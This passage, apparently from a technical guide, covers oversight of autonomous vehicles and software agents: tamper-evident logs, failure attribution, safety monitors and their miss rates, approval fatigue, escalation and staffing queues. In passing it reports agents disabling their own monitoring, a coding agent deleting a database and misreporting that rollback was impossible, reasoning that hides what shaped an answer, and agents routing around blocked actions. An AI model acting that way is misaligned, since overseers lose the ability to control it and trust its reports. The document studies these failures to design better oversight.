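The data must also be usable by people outside the company. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global rules, lists protection against manipulation, standard formats, and explanatory information from the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data may be stored on or off the vehicle as long as the interface follows a public standard.

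CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention would needlessly inflate storage costs. This objection is weak for event entries, since a few thousand of them take up less space than one photograph, but it is stronger for images. If eight cameras each save ten frames a second at 200 kilobytes a frame, a 14-second recording takes about 220 megabytes, and an hour of continuous recording takes nearly 58 gigabytes per car.

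Recording only around triggers reduces the amount of data to store, but a car that drives through a closed lane without detecting the closure or hitting anything may register no trigger and save no images.

Flight recorders avoid this by running continuously. On newer American airliners, the flight data recorder stores at least 88 kinds of measurement and keeps the last 25 hours. Older cockpit voice recorders keep only two hours. When a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time and it recorded over the event. Any log that overwrites itself needs a way to freeze its contents after an incident, and someone responsible for doing so.

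### Traces of software agents

Engineers who run software agents mostly use conventions from distributed tracing, a technique for following one request through many programs. OpenTelemetry, a commonly used open standard, divides a run into spans, each covering one step, such as a call to the model or to a tool. A span has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the step that led to it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for language models add the model's name, the amount of text processed and the tool's name.

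The links between spans let an investigator work back from a deletion to the query that prompted it, even if several agents were involved. However, the defaults suit debugging better than investigation. Prompts, tool arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive data, so by default the sample deletion would appear as a 1.3-second call to a deletion tool, with no indication of which rows it deleted. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. An audit trail needs the arguments and results of every action that changes something, plus records of the approval and what the supervisor's screen showed, which operators generally have to add themselves.

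### What companies told the Senate about remote sessions

The UN rules cover the vehicle better than they cover the people who assist it remotely. The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to an April 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs. Each company therefore largely decides what to record about a remote session. Senator Markey asked seven companies how they log and review these sessions.

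| Company | What it records | How it uses the record |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session from when the specialist opens the tool, linked to a user ID | Product reviews; safety analysis after a crash during a session |
| May Mobility | Every proposal, in the vehicle's log; screen recordings of shifts | Review tickets, training, incident analysis |
| Motional | Each interaction | Audits, incident investigations, training data for the software |
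| Nuro | Every remote interaction, in "detailed" logs | Safety analysis |
| Tesla | All remote actions | Weekly audits of selected sessions; crash reviews |
| Waymo | Every interaction and action, in its own databases | Regular audits; a US team documents crashes |
| Zoox | All inputs by remote staff | Review or audit if necessary |

All seven companies keep some record, but their answers differ most on what the remote person saw. Only Aurora and May Mobility describe recording the session or the screen as well as the person's inputs. Aurora's recording starts when a specialist opens the tool, so some other log must show how long the truck waited. Waiting for help was the main problem with remote assistance during the San Francisco power cut. Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, so an investigator would also need Tesla's log to show exactly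 when they did.

The senator also asked about data retention, and no company gave a specific period. Waymo withheld incident-level logs, calling them confidential, but in 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote-assistance program, including a visit of several days to one site. The audit is better evidence than a letter, but it covered training and procedures, so it doesn't let an outsider check the record of a particular crash.

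### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An outsider who does receive a log needs some assurance that nobody has altered it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the hash before it:

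**h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)**

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. For a toy version, let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits, starting from zero. The entries 12, 5 and 30 then give the hashes 12, 89 and 53. If somebody changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 96 and 2, and an auditor who wrote down the 53 will notice. A forger could restore the final hash to 53 by also changing the second entry to 98, but finding such a replacement is infeasible with SHA-256.

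The auditor's note is essential because anyone who controls the whole file can alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes to produce a consistent chain. The latest hash therefore has to be copied regularly to a place that person can't reach. Haber and Stornetta, who described linked timestamps in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), later founded a company that printed its hashes in the classified pages of The New York Times. An operator today might send the latest hash to an insurer or a customer every minute, though entries written since the last copy can still be altered without detection.

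Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. A million entries need 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and one neighboring hash from each round. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the root. The proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the operator doesn't have to show the auditor any other customer's data. A similar proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

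Neither method can show that an entry was true or that the log is complete. A chain would preserve the entry "success, 311 rows" even though orders were missing. If the logging program skips an event, the next entry links to the one before the gap. To test for completeness, the operator has to compare the log with an independent one. If the cloud provider counted 212 restarts and the gateway logged 209, the operator has three restarts to explain.

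### Who writes the record

Hashes protect false entries as well as true ones, so the system under supervision should not be the only source of entries. In the maintenance example, the gateway writes the record because every command passes through it. It sends the entries to storage under a separate account, where it can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The agent has no credentials for that account. If PocketOS had kept its log on the same volume as its database, the log would probably have been deleted along with the backups.

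A separate writer also protects the record from the agent itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The agent's own account still belongs in the record, as long as the log labels it as the agent's. That account can be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

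An agent's stated reasons are harder to check than its factual claims. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in test questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may differ, but an investigator who has only the written reasoning can't tell what it leaves out.

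### Clocks, missing context and volume

In the sample remote session, the car moved off 0.9 seconds before the advice arrived. The one-second tolerance in UN Regulation 157 would be too coarse to establish that order, since two recorders that both meet it can be two seconds apart. Investigators of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada had this problem on a large scale, because the clocks on many of the computers that logged the failures did not match. European rules now require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time.

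Few operators need that precision. It usually helps more to record the estimated clock error with each entry and to link every action to the message that caused it. The link shows which came first even if the clocks are wrong.

A blank field can also mislead. UN Regulation 160 requires an event data recorder to store the failure state of any sensor that had failed at the time. An agent's log should likewise distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. It should also include a copy of any web page or file that influenced a decision, since either may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

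More detail produces more entries than anyone can read. Random checks catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If one remote session in a thousand contains a serious mistake, reviewers who read 200 random sessions a week have about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one that week. They also need to pick out sessions that show signs of trouble, such as hard braking soon after advice, a tool reply that doesn't match the database log, or an approval that came faster than anyone could read the request. They should still read a few random sessions, because these signs cover only the failures somebody has thought of.

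### Privacy and retention

A robotaxi's cameras record passers-by, and an agent's log may contain customers' letters or medical details, so keeping everything forever is unwise. When a session ends, May Mobility deletes the raw data it streamed to remote staff. Its screen recordings may still show what a staff member saw, for as long as the company keeps them.

Removing identifying details can make a record less useful. UN Regulation 157 allows national law to remove the date and time from entries that investigators retrieve together with crash data, leaving only the time between each entry and the crash. EU rules also aim to allow anonymized data from event recorders. Entries without a date and time are fine for statistics on many crashes, but an investigator can't match one to a remote session without getting the time of the crash from another source.

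Operators can keep sensitive material in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that they can delete the material on schedule without breaking the chain. They must mix a secret random number into each item before hashing it, and delete that number when they delete the item. Otherwise, somebody could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

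Logs should be kept for longer than the longest likely delay before anyone asks about the events they record. After the Medicare breach, a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted two months before the Australian government heard about the breach. The law may also set a minimum period, and logs that engineers need for recovery have to last at least as long as the backups they refer to.

### Reconstructing an agent's failure

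Even when the log is complete, someone has to find where the run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes doing this by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency, since a run may have hundreds of steps and only one early mistake that matters. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the mistake.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures for evaluating methods that trace a failure to its source. Step accuracy is how often a method picks the exact step that human annotators marked as the earliest decisive error. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent among several. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. Among the methods it tested, the highest agent accuracy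 was 53.5 percent and the highest step accuracy was only 14.2 percent.

Methods have improved since, partly by presenting the log better. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a system in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. The system checks every step against these rules and passes the results to a second stage that judges the failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns the log into a graph of which steps influenced which. In its main example, the same model misplaced the error when it read the raw log but found it when it read the graph. On one part of Who&When, the method beat the previous best step accuracy of 51.6 percent and came within three steps of the error in 84 percent of cases. A margin of three steps on either side leaves a window of seven to check, which would save an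 engineer a lot of reading in a run of 200 steps but very little in a run of ten.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors rather than a single step, and counts every uncorrected error that contributed. In the sample deletion, these might include the "inactive" label, the agent's decision to trust it, and the incomplete summary.

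*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the more basic objection that reading a finished log yields only correlations. One of the studies it reviews derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs and found that one kind, inadequate verification, was also frequent in successful runs. An investigator who finds a missing check in a failed run therefore can't assume that it caused the failure. The paper proposes restoring the system to its state just before the suspected error and continuing the same agent with only the suspected item changed.

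To test whether the "inactive" label contributed to the sample deletion, investigators could restore the state before entry 48213 and run the agent 20 times with the label and 20 times without it. They need repeated runs because the agent may act differently each time. If it asks to delete the rows 18 times with the label and 4 times without it, the label very probably contributed.

To run such a test, the operator needs the log together with a saved copy of the files, database and tool results as they were at that step. The operator also needs access to the same version of the model, which the provider may have since withdrawn.

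## Decide what reaches a person, and when

A complete log helps people explain a failure afterwards, but to prevent or limit the harm, a supervisor has to learn of the problem while there is still time to act. That can happen in three ways: the supervisor notices the problem, the system asks for help, or an independent monitor raises an alarm.

### Watching, asking and monitoring

A person watching the system can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. But watching takes a lot of staff, attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and some harm, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happens too fast for a person to stop.

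Waymo relies on the car to signal when it needs human help. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its remote staff "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" to spot when they are needed. Because the staff don't have to watch the cars, a small number of people can serve the whole fleet.

This arrangement misses the errors a system makes with high confidence, because the system requests help only when its confidence is low. Suppose driving software makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them with low confidence, and gets 30 of those 100 wrong, along with 20 of the other 9,900. Even perfect remote staff could prevent only 30 of the 50 errors, because the software would not refer the other 20 to them. Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes were also confidently wrong and so did not request help.

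Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, show something similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, and after about 46 percent of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agents rarely signaled uncertainty, so users typically found errors only by inspecting the work.

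Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favorable picture, based on 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two groups of users differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that neither count shows whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Only 11 percent were to get approval before acting.

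An operator can also make the system stop at certain steps, however confident it is. Safin and Balta call this fixed pause a checkpoint, and contrast it with escalation that the agent starts itself. A checkpoint before every payment catches wrong payments even when the agent is confident in them, if the person approving them is attentive. Checkpoints suit steps that operators know in advance are dangerous, while escalation by the agent suits work where the agent's reliability varies from case to case and nobody can list the hard cases beforehand.

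An independent monitor doesn't rely on the system's assessment of itself, but it can still share the system's blind spots, and it raises false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, a language model that checks the agent's riskier commands before they run. It sees only the user's messages and the commands. The designers withhold the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the monitor. They also withhold the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the monitor can lack context it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

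### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts the results of any such monitor into four kinds: hits (alerts on harmful actions), misses (harmful actions with no alert), false alarms (alerts on harmless actions), and correct silences (harmless actions with no alert). Most monitors produce a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold yields more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the operator needs a better monitor or better evidence to feed it.

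Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless commands and missed 6.6 percent of the bad ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, or about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

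Percentages like these are hard to judge without the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It produces 9.5 hits and 199.8 false alarms on an average day. Of about 209 alerts, then, only 4.5 percent are real. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

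**share of alerts that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)**

The next table applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same invented workload.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 209 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 858 | 1.1% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 8.3 | 40 | 48 | 17% |

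The second stage removes about 800 false alarms a day, along with about one correct alert. This is probably worthwhile if people have to read the alerts, since nobody reads 858 a day carefully, but it is a bad trade if the missed action could destroy the company.

When harm is rare, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. If the 95 percent monitor caught every case of harm, that share would rise only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent. Halving its false alarms would raise the share to 8.7 percent.

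### When a review is worth its cost

A threshold should depend on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss that a review would avert if it is, and c the cost of the review. The review is worth it on average when

**p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L**

L is usually smaller than the full damage. It has to account for the chance that a reviewer misses the problem, and it excludes any damage that could be repaired without review.

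Suppose a review takes three minutes of an engineer's time, costing $5, and the engineer catches half of the harmful actions. An agent is about to delete a table that has no backup and would cost $50,000 to lose. If the deletion is wrong, a review saves $25,000 on average, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 0.02 percent. Now suppose the table has a restore point, and a wrong deletion would cost $200 in restoration work and lost time. The review then saves only $100 on average, and the threshold rises to 5 percent. An average alert from the 95 percent monitor has a 4.5 percent chance of being real, so it is worth reviewing in the first case but not quite in the second.

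The higher threshold for reversible actions is safe only if the reversal works and somebody notices the mistake before the restore point expires. The monitor's probabilities also need to be checked against the record, where about one in 20 of the actions it scored at 5 percent should turn out to have been harmful. c isn't fixed, because on a busy day each review delays the next.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review all of them, without estimating p. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that used its models and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, and reviewing those for three minutes each would take four hours. The 0.8 percent figure is rough because a language model classified the actions, judging each in isolation. An operator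 can make a better estimate from a list of its own tools.

### Alarm floods

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. Many alerts from software agents are log entries by this test, because nobody is supposed to act on them.

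The two main guides are the American standard ISA-18.2 and the industry guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition appeared in 2024. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
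| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for about a day or longer | Under 5 | Over 20 |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The average target is low because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. The guides also recommend giving about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high, because operators can't use priority to pick out the urgent alarms if most are marked high.

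If one person handled the 209 daily alerts from the earlier example in an eight-hour shift, they would get more than four every ten minutes, twice the rate that counts as poor. The 48 alerts from the two-stage monitor would come to one every ten minutes, which is the target rate. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that these figures suit large plants with central control rooms and that others should adjust them. Software teams may need different figures because an alert can take anywhere from two minutes to an afternoon to settle.

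Average alarm rates also don't show how bad the worst hours are. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff then faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion, according to HSE. Liquid was filling a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or about 12 a minute each. One a minute already counts as an alarm flood. The explosion injured 26 people.

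The operators needed to know only that a valve indicator was wrong, and they could not learn that from any number of alarms about the consequences. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators with a poor alarm system tend to abandon the alarms during an upset and look for the cause some other way. It recommends first fixing the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off often and for no good reason, because this removes a large share of the alarm load for little work.

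Grouping alarms by cause also helps. When a power cut turns off a district's traffic signals, one alert listing the affected cars is more useful than 300 separate requests. The operator still needs enough staff to answer a surge.

### Approval requests and fatigue

Approval prompts in coding agents have recreated the alarm problem. Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts, up from the 93 percent the company gave earlier.

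A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a user who approves 97 percent of commands is being strict if 99 percent are harmless. A better test is to plant a bad command and see who stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The automatic monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many harmless requests come to approve the next one without examining it.

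Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than developers working on their own code, so 13.6 percent may be too low for real work. But the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent.

Many users respond to permission prompts by switching them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some commands to run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

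As users gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's usage study, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for a long programming task. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of protection against sudden damage, because users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent).

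The automatic monitor can also miss dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. The system let through 81 percent of the actions that it should have stopped. One reason was that the monitor never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8 percent of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3 percent of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the good ones. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, since the tasks were much harder, but an operator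 can't assume that a miss rate measured on someone else's workload applies to their own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the tester study suggests that a stream of ordinary prompts is a poor way to get that review.

### Fewer and better requests

Alternatively, the user can approve a plan before the work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people at least seem to read plans. However, a plan describes only what the agent intends to do, and a command can have effects that nobody planned.

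In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked for a database update, and the command for it also dropped three tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and reporting what changed. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace. The approver in these tests was a program, but a person would benefit from the same report. With one, the engineer in the earlier sample log who approved the deletion of 311 customers would have seen that 1,904 orders would be deleted too.

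Batch review works for changes that can wait. The agent saves its changes as drafts, and a person reviews them together once or twice a day. This makes it easier to see patterns, such as 40 refunds to the same account. However, the reviewer can approve the whole batch with one click, and an agent may repeat a mistake all morning before anyone looks. Large or unusual items should therefore require separate approval, and the batch needs a size limit.

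Risk tiers reserve human attention for the actions that need it. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because version control can restore them. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to the monitor. The middle tier, edits inside the project, is the weak point. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents edited a file to get the same effect, and Ji and colleagues measured a 92.9 percent miss rate on those tasks. An action's tier should depend on its effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

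Tiers can also adapt to the user. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks in less often with people who approve nearly everything. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95 percent of requests, the agent relaxed the approval step for low-risk plans but kept it for security-sensitive files. These fixed exceptions are essential because someone who has stopped reading the requests could equally approve 95 percent of them, and that person should not lose safeguards on dangerous changes.

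Whichever method they choose, operators should check that people actually review proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors that the system blocks before they do harm. If people approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than under the company's stated policy.

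### The escalation ladder

A request that reaches a person can still go unanswered. An escalation ladder sets out who owns the case at each step, how long they have, and what happens if they don't respond. This one is for the maintenance agent's request to delete customer records:

| Step | Owner | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Gateway | 5 seconds | Block the command |
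| Approval | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes | Keep it blocked; page the backup |
| Second attempt | Backup engineer | 15 minutes | Keep it blocked; page the database owner |
| Final decision | Database owner | 4 hours | Cancel the request; the agent saves its work and stops |

Silence never counts as approval for the deletion, because the deletion can wait and may be hard to reverse. A small, reversible change could go ahead by default and be included in the next batch review. If harm is already under way, the system has to act before it contacts a person. A gateway that detects an unapproved deletion should suspend the agent's credentials immediately and then page the engineer.

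The time limits for accepting a case have to add up to less than the time budget. The robotaxi from the first section, which had two minutes to clear a street, could wait up to 70 seconds for somebody to accept the case. If a remote assistant has 20 seconds to accept and a shift lead has another 20, even the slowest answer leaves 30 of those 70 seconds unused. If neither accepts, the car begins its fallback maneuver with more than a minute left. If each person had a minute and neither accepted, the car would still be waiting for the shift lead when the two minutes ran out.

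Each step should also reach someone with more authority, or it only adds delay. At Waymo, ordinary remote staff can only advise. Reuters reports that the American team that handles crashes and safety incidents can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo says the team has never done this outside training.

A refusal also needs a next step, because an agent that can't do something one way may try a worse way. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked it and asked the user what to do. In general, a blocked command goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the case goes to the user or, if no user is present, the program shuts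 down.

Once the ladder is in use, the operator can measure how well cases move up it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* measures the time until someone acknowledges a case separately from the time until they are competently in control, and also counts what the system did in between. If an engineer taps "acknowledge" on a phone after ten seconds and opens a laptop eight minutes later, the page doesn't reach the backup and the problem has eight minutes to grow. The clock for each step should therefore run until the owner starts work on the case.

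## Work out how many systems one person can supervise

The time limits on an escalation ladder can be met only if someone is free to take the case. That depends on how many systems share a supervisor, how often each system needs help, and how long the help takes.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Its usual form is

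**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set it going again. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise ten such robots, a fan-out of ten, because the person can attend to the other nine while the first one works. Similarly, if a coding agent runs for 12 minutes between questions and its user takes four minutes to read the result and reply, the user can keep four agents busy.

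This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots are alike, that they never need help at the same time, and that the person loses no time switching between them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added each vehicle's waiting time to the interaction time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to recall what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. In their simulations, these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. If the robot in the first example waits a minute each time, its fan-out falls from ten to five and a half.

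Experiments with people also show a limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance drops once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. That figure is a useful warning for other work, although a missile operator tracks the same vehicles throughout and a robotaxi assistant gets a new case each time.

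### Supervisors as a queue

Fan-out describes one person with a fixed group of machines. Robotaxi companies usually send requests to a shared pool of staff, which works like a call center, and the mathematics of call centers applies. The offered load is the average number of people that the requests would keep busy:

**offered load = requests per hour × hours per request**

**utilization = offered load / staff on duty**

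Waymo has 3,000 vehicles and 70 remote staff on duty. Suppose each vehicle makes two requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds (both figures are invented for illustration). The fleet then makes 6,000 requests an hour, the offered load is 50, and utilization is 71 percent.

The fan-out formula gives the same load. Each car runs for 29.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of a person's time, so its fan-out is 60, and 3,000 cars need 50 people. But 50 people would be enough only if they worked every second of the hour and each request arrived just as someone became free. Since requests come irregularly, the line would become very long.

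The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges, estimates how many people above the offered load are enough. With load A and N staff, the probability that a request has to wait is

**P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N−A)**

Requests that do wait spend an average of S/(N−A) in the queue, where S is the time each request takes. For 70 staff and 30-second requests, the results are:

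| Requests an hour | Offered load | Utilization | Share that wait | Average wait of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 50 | 71% | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| 7,200 | 60 | 86% | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 8,100 | 67.5 | 96% | 68% | 12 seconds |
| 9,000 | 75 | 107% | Nearly all | Grows until requests fall |

At 7,200 requests an hour, waiting times would show little sign of a problem, even though a further 17 percent increase in requests would use up the remaining capacity. A manager who tracks utilization would notice the problem earlier than one who looks only at waiting times.

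Requests wait much less with one large pool of people than with several small ones. If the company split the same work among ten separate teams of seven, utilization would still be 71 percent, but 32 percent of requests would wait, for an average of 15 seconds. Waymo assigns each request only to somebody certified for that type, which is sensible but divides the pool. A site failure also shrinks it. If the 70 people were spread evenly over Waymo's four centers and one lost power, the remaining staff would be about 95 percent utilized.

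In the last row of the table, requests have risen by half, to 9,000 an hour. Seventy people can answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After about 16 minutes, the wait for a new request passes 70 seconds, the longest the stopped robotaxi in the first section could spend in the queue. After an hour, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits over four minutes. Even if requests then fell back to 6,000 an hour, the staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

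A quarter of the fleet is enough to cause this. If 750 cars request help six times an hour instead of twice, the total reaches 9,000 requests an hour. Erlang C doesn't predict such a surge, because it assumes that requests arrive independently. That assumption is reasonable when one car meets a double-parked van and another meets a fallen branch, but it fails when a single event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

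### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of December 20, 2025 was such an event. The California Public Utilities Commission asked for accounts of it, and Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments too. Together, the filings give this sequence:

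| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation behind the outage and have to move a Waymo car blocking traffic | City |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm dark signals rise far above normal | Waymo |
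| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a car blocking a fire unit | City |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stranded cars peak | City |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two for each vehicle in the area. After more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which the city calculates could mean up to 64 retrievals.

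Waymo warns against using the count of 1,593 to measure its effect on traffic. The count includes cars held up by congestion, other drivers' erratic behavior or another stationary vehicle, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The company also argues that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. These objections to the total are fair, but they don't account for the ambulance incident, which appears in the fire department's dispatch records.

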